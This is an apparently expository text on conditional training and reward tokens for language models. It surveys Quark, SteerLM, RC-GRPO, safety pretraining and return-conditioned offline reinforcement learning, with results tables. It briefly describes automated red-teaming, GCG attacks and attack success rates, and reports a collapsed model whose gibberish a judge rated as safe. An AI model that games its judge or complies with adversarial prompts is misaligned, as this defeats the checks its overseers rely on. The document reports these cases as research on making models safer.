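A control token resembles an instruction such as "be polite", but its meaning is fixed when the training data is built, since every text that follows the token has the rating it stands for. The effect of an instruction depends on what tended to follow similar sentences in the training data.

Both can lose out to the surrounding text. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this with a corpus that mixes Wikipedia and Reddit. A model with no label has to infer the source $s$ from the context $h$, so its probability for the next token $w$ is an average over the possible sources:

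$$\pi(w\mid h) = \sum_{s} \Pr(s\mid h)\;\pi(w\mid s,h).$$

The writer of the context controls the factor $\Pr(s\mid h)$, and a few Reddit-like sentences can make the model write like Reddit. Supplying a label removes that factor. But a network learns to use the label only as far as it improves prediction beyond what the context already reveals. If earlier sentences reveal the rating, training does little to make the network use the label.

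Castillo's team therefore spliced segments of their pretraining documents to make the context less informative. They also extended the two labels of Korbak's method to 844 features of the upcoming text. Their 3-billion-parameter model reads these features through a separate encoder that the text cannot write to. When the user sets no features, the model predicts those of the next segment and conditions on that prediction. They report that this method steers more strongly than prompting or editing activations on comparable open models, and that it resists adversarial prompts that defeat those methods.

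Guidance at decoding time changes how the model generates without changing the model itself. The simplest form is rejection sampling, in which we generate a response, check it and try again if it is bad. Korbak and colleagues describe this as another way of sampling from the same posterior. In the example, the accepted responses are again 60% B and 40% C, and each takes two attempts on average. If only one response in a thousand were good, each would take a thousand attempts on average. More elaborate methods use a separate classifier or small language model to estimate the ratio in the next-token formula, and apply it at every step. Luo and colleagues note that this ratio is difficult to estimate because feedback exists only for complete responses. Conditional training does this estimation during training, so generation takes no more compute than usual.

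Predicting the rating reverses the order. If the token comes after the text, the loss on the text is the ordinary one and the model learns to grade. Its writing has no reason to improve. The two tasks are linked through Bayes' rule, because

$$\log\frac{p(y\mid x,\text{good})}{p(y\mid x,\text{bad})} = \log\frac{p(\text{good}\mid x,y)}{p(\text{bad}\mid x,y)} - \log\frac{p(\text{good}\mid x)}{p(\text{bad}\mid x)}.$$

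A conditional model is therefore also an implicit grader, since we can score a response by comparing its probability under the two labels. The last term is constant across responses to the same prompt.

### From control codes to Decision Transformer

Researchers were conditioning text on explicit attributes by 2017. CTRL, a 2019 language model from Keskar and colleagues, did so at a larger scale with control codes. According to Castillo and colleagues, these codes came from the text's existing structure, such as its web address or the section of Reddit it appeared in. Such a code indicates where a text came from, and any connection with quality is incidental.

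Reinforcement learning researchers developed the idea separately. In 2019 Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning in a paper subtitled "Don't predict rewards – just map them to actions". The policy takes the desired reward as an input and learns by supervised training which actions went with it. Kumar, Peng and Levine proposed reward-conditioned policies the same year.

Decision Transformer, by Chen and colleagues (2021), applied the architecture of language models to this problem. It represents each recorded episode as a sequence of steps, each with a return-to-go, a state and an action. The return-to-go is the sum of rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The transformer learns to predict each action from everything before it in the sequence. To use the model, we set the first return-to-go to a target return, say 90, and let the model act. If the first action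 earns a reward of 10, the next return-to-go is 80. The model is trained by ordinary supervised learning on stored data and uses no value function or planning.

For a text that receives one rating at the end, the return-to-go stays the same until the last token, so writing it once at the start is enough. With two or more rating levels, this method is conditional training.

### Quark

Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, combined reward tokens with repeated sampling and a KL penalty. The algorithm starts with a pool of responses from the original model, each with a reward, and repeats a cycle:

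1. Sort the whole pool by reward and cut it into $K$ equal parts, or quantiles. Each quantile has its own token.
2. Train on all quantiles in equal measure, with each response behind its token and a penalty for diverging from the original model.
3. Generate new responses behind the top token, score them and add them to the pool.

With $K=5$ and a pool in the reference proportions, the top fifth contains all the C's, and the fifth below it is all B. If a model that has learned the top token perfectly then adds a second batch of the same size, all C, C makes up 60% of the pool and fills three of the five quantiles. Quark's labels are relative, so the standard for the top token rises as the pool improves.

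The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original model to the new one, computed exactly at each token. RLHF uses the opposite direction, and the difference changes the target. If $q$ is the next-token distribution in a quantile, the loss is lowest at

$$\frac{q+\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}{1+\beta},$$

a mixture of the two distributions. At Quark's default of $\beta=0.05$, the original model makes up slightly under 5% of it. Because of this share, any token that the original model might have written keeps some probability, including bad ones.

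The main test was to make GPT-2 less toxic. Lu's team trained on 85,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, with scores from Google's Perspective API as the reward. They sampled 25 continuations for each of 10,000 test prompts and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so a low value suggests fluent writing.

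| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 11.3 |
| GeDi (guidance at decoding time) | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts (guidance at decoding time) | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| PPO | 4.4% | 14.3 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 12.5 |

Quark had a large advantage over guidance and a small one over PPO. The same classifier supplied the reward and the test scores, so the human ratings are more informative than those scores. Judges were evenly split on whether Quark or PPO was less toxic, choosing each in 12% of pairs, but they preferred Quark's fluency by 28% to 18%. On creative-writing prompts, which neither method had trained on, they favoured Quark on toxicity by 15% to 8%. In a second task, the models had to continue negative prompts in a positive tone. GPT-2 never succeeded, while CTRL succeeded 19% of the time, PPO 43% and Quark 47%.

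Lu's team also tested what the lower quantiles contribute. Training on the top quantile alone, which amounts to filtering, cut the toxic share on validation prompts from 3.5% to 1.4%. But perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. They suspect the model overfit the small top quantile. This supports the argument for keeping bad text, at least for a model the size of GPT-2. Filtering in the same way without a reward token gave a toxic share of 14.6%. It is unclear why the two versions differ so much, since a token that never varies carries no information.

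A third task was to reduce repetition in GPT-2's text. Quark reduced it less than unlikelihood training did, which penalizes repetition directly, and the two together worked best. Human judges gave the combination 3.87 for overall quality, compared with 3.00 for unlikelihood training alone and 2.77 for Quark alone.

### Several ratings at once

SteerLM, which Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced in 2023, conditions on several graded attributes at once. People rate responses for qualities such as helpfulness and humour, and a model learns to predict these ratings. That model then annotates much larger datasets of prompts and responses. A language model learns to produce each response from the prompt and the response's attribute values. The operator chooses these values when using the model. According to *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024), the original version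 used existing datasets to train the language model and could add a single round of fine-tuning on the model's own samples.

The method takes little compute by the standards of RLHF. *HelpSteer* (2023) used a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to predict nine attributes, then trained the 70-billion-parameter version on the annotated text for 800 steps of 128 examples each, about two passes through the data.

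Separate attributes are more useful when they vary independently. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) collected ratings from 0 to 4 for the helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity of 21,362 responses. Verbosity had almost no correlation with helpfulness (0.06), so the data contain both short and long helpful answers, and a user can reasonably ask for either. But correctness had a correlation of 0.94 with helpfulness, so a user who asked for a very helpful but incorrect answer would be asking for a combination that hardly occurs in the data.

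Consistent ratings also took considerable work. Agreement on helpfulness was only 0.47 at first, on a scale where 1 is perfect. It reached 0.79 after clearer guidelines, at least three raters per response and the removal of about half of all annotations. Agreement on coherence and complexity remained much lower, at about 0.43. The argument behind the table of labels above implies that requesting an attribute with noisy ratings changes the model's output less.

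Plain SteerLM has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* tested its own implementation of SteerLM on dialogue. The model moved far from the fine-tuned reference and reached a very high perplexity, while direct preference optimization stayed close. The implementation differed from the original in several ways, so this result is weak evidence about SteerLM itself. NVIDIA's later version, SteerLM 2.0, derives its target from Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, and trains the model towards that target by minimising a KL divergence.

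### Reward tokens inside reinforcement learning

*RC-GRPO* (Zhong, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses reward tokens to help reinforcement learning. GRPO provides no training signal when all samples in a group have equal rewards, and fine-tuning on expert demonstrations makes such groups common. If a model solves a task 95% of the time, every sample succeeds in 77% of groups of five.

The method first fine-tunes the model on equal numbers of successful and failed attempts, with a high-reward token before each success and a low-reward token before each failure. During GRPO, each sample in a group gets one of the two tokens at random. If the model succeeded 95% of the time with one token and 5% with the other, only about 6% of groups would have the same reward for every sample. After training, the model always receives the high-reward token.

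Zhong's team tested this on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard in which a model has to call software tools over several turns. They trained on 720 tasks and tested on 80.

| Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | GRPO | 48.75% | 35.00% |
| Successes only | GRPO with reward tokens | 46.25% | 35.00% |
| Both, with reward tokens | GRPO | 73.75% | 46.25% |
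| Both, with reward tokens | GRPO with reward tokens | 85.00% | 48.75% |

Most of the improvement comes from conditional fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning with tokens. For Qwen, conditional fine-tuning solves 20 more of the 80 tasks, and using the tokens in GRPO adds another 9. For Llama, the tokens in GRPO add 2. The training settings also differed. Conditional fine-tuning made five passes over twice as much data, while ordinary fine-tuning made two passes. In reinforcement learning, the full method used a batch size of 256, while the GRPO baseline used 64.

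Zhong and colleagues explain the gain from tokens in GRPO by proving that different success rates under the two tokens guarantee some variance in each group's rewards. However, variance alone is not enough for learning. If every sample with the high-reward token succeeds and every sample with the other fails, all the high-reward samples get positive advantages, but there are no failures among them to learn from. Raising the probability of everything a policy produces, in proportion to how often it produces it, leaves the policy unchanged on average. Useful updates still have to come from differences between samples with the same token. The tokens may preserve such differences for longer, since the model keeps trying things under the low-reward token that it no longer tries under the high-reward one.

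### Asking for a higher rating than the data contain

If no response in the data has the requested rating, $p(c\mid x)$ is zero and Bayes' rule gives 0/0. The training loss has no term with that rating, so what the model does when given it doesn't affect the loss. Luo and colleagues state that the optimum for their version of the method, which conditions on a written comment, is likewise defined only for feedback that can occur in the data.

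The effect of conditioning on a rating that never appeared in training depends on how the model represents ratings. If each rating is a separate token, the unseen token has an arbitrary embedding and its effect is unpredictable. If the model reads the reward as a number, as Decision Transformer does, it has to extrapolate when given a 3 after seeing only 0, 1 and 2. It may continue a trend, for instance towards more polite text, or it may produce nonsense, and we can't tell which from the training loss.

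Low return coverage, where the requested rating is present but rare, causes a milder form of the problem. In a file of 100 responses from the example, a request for a 2 depends on the 20 copies of C, about as many effective samples as reward-weighted regression had at beta = 0.2. The other 80 responses still help to train the shared parameters, but they contain no direct information about what a 2 looks like. A rating can also be common in the file as a whole but absent for a particular kind of prompt. Quark sorts the responses to all prompts together and gives the top token to the highest fifth of the pool, so difficult prompts may have few or no responses with that token. The model then has to generalize from what the token meant for other prompts.

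Even with perfect coverage, the ideal model only reproduces the responses that earned the requested rating, so on average it can do no better than the best-rated part of its data. Quark gets past this limit by collecting new samples conditioned on the top token. Some of them score higher than anything in the old pool, and the next sorting assigns them the top token.

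## Experiments with feedback during pretraining

Quark, SteerLM and RC-GRPO all start from a model that has finished pretraining and so has already learned to imitate bad text. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues instead supplied the ratings from the start of pretraining. They compared five objectives on small models, and later groups have applied parts of the idea to models more than ten times as large.

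### The 2023 comparison

Every model used the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, about the most efficient amount for that size. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information, and following PEP 8, the Python style guide. The first two used 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection, and the third used 1.5 million Python files from GitHub. For personal information, a detection program counted names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details, and the reward was the negative of the count per character.

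For each task, the team trained a baseline with the standard language-modelling loss and other models with filtering, conditional training, unlikelihood, reward-weighted regression (RWR) and advantage-weighted regression (AWR).

Conditional training used strict thresholds. In the personal-information and style tasks, a sentence or line was labelled "good" only if the checker found nothing wrong with it. The researchers later said they tended to label only about the safest 5% of sentences "good" and the rest "bad", so most "bad" text was ordinary. If sentences in the two groups are equally long, the "good" text came to about 170 million tokens, and the model probably learned most of its general ability from text labelled "bad".

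The misalignment score measures how often a model does what it should avoid. The team sampled 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt, apart from the "good" token for conditional models, and averaged the negative of their rewards. For toxicity, this is the classifier's average probability that a text is toxic. As with Quark, the training rewards and the test scores came from the same programs, so the score cannot show whether a model has learned to exploit those programs' errors.

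The second measure, for general ability, is the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. The team drew 4,096 texts $x_i$ from GPT-3 and computed

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{GPT-3}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{p_{\text{GPT-3}}(x_i)}{\pi_\theta(x_i)}.$$

For the Python task, Codex, a model trained on code, replaced GPT-3. A low value means that the small model assigns high probability to the large model's text, which usually correlates with ability. But GPT-3 sometimes writes toxic text, so a model that has learned to avoid such text gets a worse value. If the reference model in the running example replaced GPT-3, the value would be 0.33 nats for the reward-tilted distribution at beta = 1 and infinite for a model that never answered A. Korbak's team acknowledge that the measure favours models trained the way GPT-3 was, so they also ran ordinary benchmarks.

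### Results

Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score by a factor of about 13, from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It had the best combination of the two measures on the toxicity task, and no other feedback objective beat it on both measures in the other two tasks. The scores for conditional training and filtering were still falling when training ended.

Filtering had the lowest or second-lowest misalignment in every task and beat conditional training on Python style. However, it reduced ability more than any other method on the personal information and Python style tasks, as measured by KL divergence. Unlikelihood training greatly reduced toxicity but did little for the other two tasks.

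RWR and AWR improved the misalignment score only slightly and considerably reduced the models' ability. The published settings may explain the small improvement. In the toxicity task, rewards range from −1 to 0, and the team used beta = 1 for RWR. The most toxic sentence has a weight of $e^{-1}=0.37$, compared with 1 for a harmless one, so even a perfect fit would reduce its relative probability by a factor of only 2.7. For personal information, the team used beta = 10. A 50-character sentence containing one name has a reward of −0.02 and a weight of 0.998, so the target is almost the same as for plain pretraining. The team chose these values by comparing misalignment and KL divergence across several settings, so stronger weighting may have reduced ability too much. Still, the result is stronger evidence against these weights in this setting than against exponential weighting in general.

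To see what the models had learned about language, the team fine-tuned them on eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, and averaged the scores:

| Pretraining objective | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
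| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

A network with no pretraining scored 53.4, so RWR gained little from training on 3.32 billion tokens in the toxicity task. The weights may not be the only cause, because the team tuned batch size separately for each method. In this task, RWR and AWR ended up with batches 16 times as large as the other methods, and therefore one sixteenth as many updates for the same number of tokens. In the personal-information task, where all methods used the same batch size, RWR and AWR came close to the baseline.

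Conditional training also slightly exceeded the baseline's accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. But on HumanEval, which tests whether models can write working programs, the ordinary loss had a clearer advantage. Only filtering matched it, when each model had 100 attempts per problem. Filtering, RWR and AWR all matched or beat conditional training there. Labels for following a style guide evidently need not help a model write code that runs.

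Conditional training made the output somewhat less varied, and filtering had the same effect to a lesser degree. None of the methods made the output collapse into repetitive text.

### Adversarial prompts

Unprompted samples say little about how a model responds to someone who is trying to provoke it. For this, Korbak and colleagues used InstructGPT as an automated adversary, a procedure known as red-teaming. It started with a pool of prompts likely to cause trouble and ran for ten rounds:

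1. The model under test answers each new prompt 512 times, and the average misalignment score of the answers becomes the prompt's score $u$.
2. The program draws four prompts from the pool with weights proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$, so prompts that worked well are more likely to come up.
3. InstructGPT sees these four as examples and writes 20 new completions, which join the pool.

The team repeated the whole procedure ten times for each model and task. Conditional training and filtering were generally the most robust methods. On toxicity and personal information, the conditional model's average score after ten rounds was up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. Unlikelihood was by far the most robust method on toxicity but the least robust on personal information.

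The results for the most effective individual prompts are more mixed. On toxicity, a crude insult got an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model, while the worst prompt found for the conditional model scored 0.16 and the worst for the unlikelihood model 0.008. But on personal information, the worst prompt for the conditional model scored 0.058, higher than the 0.036 for the ordinary model. That prompt was a list of email addresses, which may well outweigh a "good" token at the start. Scores were still rising for every method after ten rounds, so a more persistent adversary would have found worse prompts.

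### Pretraining against late fine-tuning

The most influential claim of the 2023 study is that using feedback from the start of pretraining works better than adding it later. The team took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used the feedback objectives for the rest, about 1.6 billion or 330 million tokens. Neither late start matched conditional training from the start on any of the three tasks.

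For personal information, the final misalignment scores were 0.0013 with feedback throughout training, 0.0018 with feedback in the last half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. (The paper gives the last tenth as 3.3 billion tokens, apparently an error for 330 million.) Under red-teaming, the model trained with feedback throughout took ten rounds to reach the misalignment score that a fine-tuned model had after one.

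Korbak and colleagues concluded that learning good behaviour from the start is more effective than learning bad behaviour and then trying to unlearn it. They have called this idea the fresh start hypothesis, and they acknowledge that they lack strong evidence for it. In support, they cite earlier findings that large models tend to retain their training data and that this tendency grows with size.

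The target distribution is the same whether the network starts from random parameters or from an ordinary pretrained model, so it gives no reason to expect the order of training to matter. If the order does matter, it must be because real training stops before reaching the target or because the starting point affects which solution the network finds.

The comparison also varies both the timing and the amount of feedback. The model with feedback from the start saw 3.3 billion rated tokens, ten times as many as the model whose feedback started 90% of the way through training. A model that saw the same number of rated tokens late in training might have done as well. Late conditional training also had to introduce two new tokens into a trained model, which noticeably worsened both alignment and ability for the first 100 million tokens. The shorter run therefore spent almost a third of its length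 recovering. Still, 10% of the training budget is far more than developers usually spent on fine-tuning at the time. The team cites shares between 0.1% and 1.6%.

The study did not test its method against well-tuned reinforcement learning either. The team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left those runs out because they were not competitive with supervised fine-tuning. Their poor performance could reflect the difficulty of tuning the algorithm on a 124-million-parameter model as easily as a weakness of the approach. The results support conditional pretraining over late supervised fine-tuning in small models, but they don't show how it compares with the RLHF used for products such as ChatGPT.

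### Control tokens in PaLM 2

Google used control tokens to reduce toxicity in PaLM 2, a much larger language model that it released in 2023. Korbak and colleagues mention it as follow-up work that got good results with tokens in only a fraction of the pretraining data. If a fraction is enough, much less data needs to be rated. But *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining corpus, notes that Google did not describe the method in enough detail for others to reproduce it. It adds that Google identified toxic text with the Perspective API but reported neither the threshold nor whether it scored sentences or whole documents. PaLM 2 therefore shows that a large developer found the method worth using, but provides little evidence of how well it works.

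Labels that give a text's source can have a similar effect. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) repeated Korbak's toxicity measurement with models conditioned on the web address of English Wikipedia. The address reduced toxicity even in a model pretrained without such labels, which suggests that an ordinary model already links an address to a style of writing. The reduction was larger in a model pretrained with them, which fits the view that the link is stronger if the label is there throughout pretraining.

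### A tag for harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) ran a larger open experiment, training models with 1.7 billion parameters. They rated web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and combined several changes to the data with a special tag for harmful text. Unlike the control tokens of conditional training, the tag appears at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text and never in safe text. The model has to predict it like any other token.

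An ideal model would therefore give the tag a probability of roughly

$$p(\text{tag}\mid x,y_{\le t}) \approx 0.05\;p(\text{unsafe}\mid x,y_{\le t})$$

after any beginning of a text in which no tag has yet appeared. This makes the tag's probability a running estimate of whether the text is harmful, and the model computes it without a separate classifier.

Safe Beam Search uses this estimate during generation. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial responses, extends each with its most probable next tokens, and keeps the most probable results. The safe version also computes the probability that the tag comes next after each candidate, and discards the half for which it is highest. It then keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates.

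In the running example, suppose that A is unsafe, that A and B start with the same token, and that C starts with another. After the shared token, the chance of an unsafe response is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so the tag has a probability of about 0.03. After C's first token, the tag's probability is zero. With these two candidates, the search discards the shared token and always answers C. If A shared its first token with C instead, the search would always answer B. The search's answer therefore depends on the wording of the unsafe response, and it differs from conditional training, which gives B 60% of the time and C 40%. Because the rule only compares candidates with each other, it also keeps half of them and discards the rest even when all are harmless or all are harmful.

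Maini and colleagues measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests with which a model complies. Before any instruction tuning, it was 44% for a model with standard pretraining and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. After instruction tuning that included examples of refusals, all models had low rates. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no connection to safety. This harmless training undid much of the standard model's safety tuning, and the differences between pretraining methods reappeared:

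| Pretraining | Attack success after mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unmodified data | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| Also rewritten versions of text rated 1–3 | 33.6% |
| Also refusals based on text rated 4–5 | 25.1% |
| Also educational texts on why such content is harmful | 20.0% |
| Full method, with the tag and Safe Beam Search | 8.4% |

Training only on the safest text made the model slightly more vulnerable than training on all the text. In Korbak's study, filtering was one of the best methods for safety, but the two research groups measured different things. A model that has never read toxic text is unlikely to write any unprompted, but it may not recognise a harmful request it should refuse.

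More than half of the total reduction came from new text written by another model, a different intervention from rating existing text. The researchers attribute the benefit of the last data step to the model beginning to internalise ethical principles. A simpler explanation is that each step added more text in which harmful topics lead to a warning or refusal, and language models reproduce such patterns.

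After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 8% for the model that learned the tag in pretraining and about 30% for the model that learned it only in fine-tuning. This is the most relevant comparison for the question of timing, but the gap also reflects a difference in data. The first model was trained with the full method, which includes rewritten data and refusals, while the paper describes the second as having standard pretraining.

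### When to begin

Some of the same researchers varied when the interventions began. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each. One model received the rewritten text, refusals and tags from the start, and two others received them after 20% and 60% of the tokens. A fourth model, labelled 100%, never received them.

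Before the starting point, the models trained only on text rated safe. The study therefore tests whether to introduce carefully presented harmful material from the start of training or after a period of training only on safe text. It is a poor test of unlearning, because none of the models first learned from unmodified harmful text and were then trained to correct for it.

The best time to introduce the tag depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, starting at 20% or 60% gave the safest models both before and after instruction tuning, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe before tuning. With Safe Beam Search, starting at 0% was best. After fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at 0% was still best with Safe Beam Search, while starting at 0% or 20% was best with ordinary sampling. A simple classifier could separate safe from harmful text most easily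 using the internal activations of models trained with the tag from the beginning. This fits the results for Safe Beam Search, which relies on the tag being an accurate signal.

Sam and colleagues also attacked the models using GCG, an algorithm that searches for text that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model comply. With Safe Beam Search, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted these attacks much better than the other two. The starting point made no noticeable difference with ordinary sampling.

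Starting early did not obviously reduce ability. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 37.2% when starting at 0% of the way through pretraining, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60%, and 36.1% with safe text only. The largest difference was on the factual questions of TriviaQA, where the model that started at 0% scored 12.7% and the one that started at 60% scored 5.8%.

Sam and colleagues note that starting earlier also increases the total amount of safety text. They argue that amount alone cannot explain the results, since the models with the most safety text were not consistently the safest. This is a fair argument against the view that more safety text is always better, but it does not separate the effect of timing from that of amount. The variation they report for attack rates comes from repeated sampling, so it does not show how much a second pretraining run with the same schedule would differ.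 I would not conclude much about the choice between 20% and 60% from this evidence.

### Judging the model's own continuations

In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) at Meta replaced fixed ratings with a judge that works during training, a method they call self-improving pretraining. They split documents into a beginning and a 128-token continuation. The possible continuations are the original, a stronger model's rewrite of it, and new ones sampled from the model in training. The judge, also a stronger model, scores them for qualities such as safety or factual accuracy.

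The method uses two different objectives and no control tokens. The main experiments continued the pretraining of a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters, using online direct preference optimization (DPO). The loss raised the probability of the highest-scoring continuation (the preferred response) relative to the lowest-scoring one (the dispreferred response). When the team trained the same architecture from scratch, they used reward-filtered likelihood, the ordinary loss on the highest-scoring continuation alone. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning filters in the same way, but here the candidates included the original and rewritten text.

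Continued pretraining for safety ran for 2,000 steps, with 16 continuations sampled for each prefix. It raised the average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1, while ordinary training on the same data lowered it to 75.5. A separate run for factual accuracy raised the factuality score from 42.3 to 57.6.

The choice of objective made a clear difference in the safety runs:

| Continued pretraining | Safety score | Quality: win rate against the starting model |
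|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on original text | 75.5 | 54.5% |
| Ordinary loss on rewritten text | 86.5 | 52.7% |
| Reward-filtered likelihood, one sample or the rewrite | 85.0 | 49.0% |
| Online DPO, one sample or the rewrite | 81.9 | 60.2% |
| Online DPO, 16 samples or the original | 91.1 | 73.6% |
| Ordinary loss on one unjudged sample | 99.5 | 2.0% |

The last model had collapsed into meaningless strings of words and symbols, which the judge rated as safe. A safety score is therefore informative only alongside a measure of quality. With a single sample, DPO improved quality more than filtering did but improved safety less. DPO beat filtering on both measures only when the judge had 16 samples to choose from, which requires generating much more text. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the method is slower than next-token training, but argue that compute will become cheaper while new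 text runs short.

The runs from scratch provide less evidence about the judge's effect. The safety score was 85.2 with the ordinary loss on original text, 96.7 with the same loss on rewritten text, and 97.5 with reward-filtered likelihood on samples and rewrites. Nearly all of the safety gain came from rewriting the data. The judge had a larger effect on quality, as the win rate against the original Llama model was 1.6% with rewriting alone and 32.4% with the full method.

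### Is learning easier than unlearning?

The experiments at Meta cast some doubt on a strong version of the hypothesis. A further 2,000 training steps removed much of the Llama model's unsafe behaviour on these tests, even though it had already finished ordinary pretraining. The models trained from scratch scored higher on safety, but they wrote much worse text and were trained with a different objective, so comparing the two sets of runs does not isolate the effect of starting early.

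*Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which studies how text about AI in the pretraining data affects a model's later behaviour, compares early and late training more directly. The researchers added synthetic text with positive examples of AI behaviour either throughout training or in a final stage of 1 billion tokens. After the usual post-training, models that saw the text throughout gave misaligned answers in 13.2% of cases, compared with 15.2% for those that saw it in the final stage. Before post-training, adding the text late had the larger effect. The researchers conclude that such data may not need to be present from the start.

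So a model that has learned bad behaviour can probably still be corrected, at least on the behaviour these tests measure. There is a stronger case that early feedback helps safe behaviour survive later training. In the experiments with 1.7-billion-parameter models, every version looked safe after instruction tuning, and differences appeared only after fine-tuning on mathematics. If that result holds with the data kept equal, the practical reason to put feedback into pretraining is that developers and users will keep fine-tuning the model, often without checking whether it is still safe.

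## Rated text as an offline reinforcement-learning problem

Conditional training has a close relative in offline reinforcement learning, which tries to learn a good policy from a fixed record of past decisions. Researchers in that field call Decision Transformer and similar methods return-conditioned supervised learning, and they have proved when a request for a high return succeeds. Most of their work concerns robots and games, so using it for language takes some translation:

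| Offline reinforcement learning | Rated text |
|---|---|
| State | The prompt and all the text so far |
| Action | The next token |
| Transition to the next state | Appending the token, and sometimes a user's reply or a tool's output |
| Return | The rating |
| Log | The stored text with its ratings |
| Behaviour policy | Whoever or whatever wrote the text |

The behaviour policy is usually imperfect. For web text, it is a mixture of everyone who wrote the documents, and for responses sampled from the reference model, it is the reference model.

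### When a request for a high return succeeds

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, consider a model that has learned perfectly, from unlimited data, which actions went with which returns. They bound how far its average return $J$ can fall short of the return $f$ that the user requests:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(s_1)] - J(\pi_f) \;\le\; \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

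Here $s_1$ is the starting state, $H$ is the number of steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1. The theorem has three assumptions:

- Return coverage: from every starting state, at least a share $\alpha$ of the logged episodes earn exactly the requested return.
- Near-determinism: each action leads to its usual reward and next state, except with a probability of at most $\epsilon$. The starting state may be random.
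- Consistency: the request falls by each reward as the agent earns it, as it does in Decision Transformer.

Suppose a task has ten steps, the highest possible return is 10, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001. If a tenth of the logged episodes earn the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If only one in a hundred does, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the highest possible return. Chance matters more when the requested return is rare, because luck may explain a larger share of the episodes that earned it. In a fully deterministic environment, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model earns the return we request, so requesting the best achievable return gives an optimal policy.

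Changing the request does not always help when outcomes are random. In one of Brandfonbrener's examples, with $\epsilon=0.1$, one action succeeds 90% of the time but makes up only 10% of the log, while the other succeeds 10% of the time and makes up the rest. Each produces 9 successes per 100 logged episodes, so a model asked for success chooses them equally often and succeeds half the time. That is better than the behaviour policy's 18% but far below 90%, and the only other possible request is for failure.

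### Lucky returns

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambling game in which the agent loses money by asking for a return it could have had for certain. One action always pays 1. A second pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average, and a third never pays exactly 1. The log contains all three equally often. Among the episodes that paid 1, two thirds used the safe action and one third the gamble. A model that requests a reward of 1 copies those proportions and earns

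$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) = -0.17$$

on average. More data of the same kind would not change this.

Paster and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model reliably achieves the outcome it conditions on only if, given the history, that outcome provides no further information about the environment's random events. A payout of 1 fails this condition because it implies that any gamble succeeded.

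Their remedy, ESPER, conditions on expected returns. It clusters episodes by what the agent did, keeping the clusters as independent as possible of how chance events turned out, and replaces each episode's return with its cluster's average. In the gambling game, the clusters can be the three actions, and only the safe action has an average return of 1. On a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER won 81% of games at its best setting. Return conditioning won 57%, and training it on 20 times as much data made no difference. ESPER's clustering needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, and its adversarial training can be sensitive to the settings.

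### Where language is random

When a language model appends a token, the next state is certain. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) shows that this makes training loss a useful guide to performance when fine-tuning on successful responses. If the model's loss on those responses exceeds the ideal model's by $\Delta$ nats per response, their success rates differ by at most $\sqrt{\Delta/2}$, so an excess of 0.02 nats lowers the success rate by at most 10 percentage points. In many other environments, small errors take a policy into situations that its training data did not cover, and a low training loss is then weak evidence of good performance.

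Users reply to the same question in different ways, a search tool can return different pages on different days, and human raters often disagree. An episode can therefore get a high rating by chance, even when the model wrote every word of it.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The plain answer always gets a rating of 4. The provocative one gets a 5 with probability 0.3 and otherwise a 1, for a mean of 2.2. The reference model gives each answer a probability of 0.5.

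| Method | Probability of the plain answer | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 3.10 |
| Conditioning on a rating of 5 | 0 | 2.20 |
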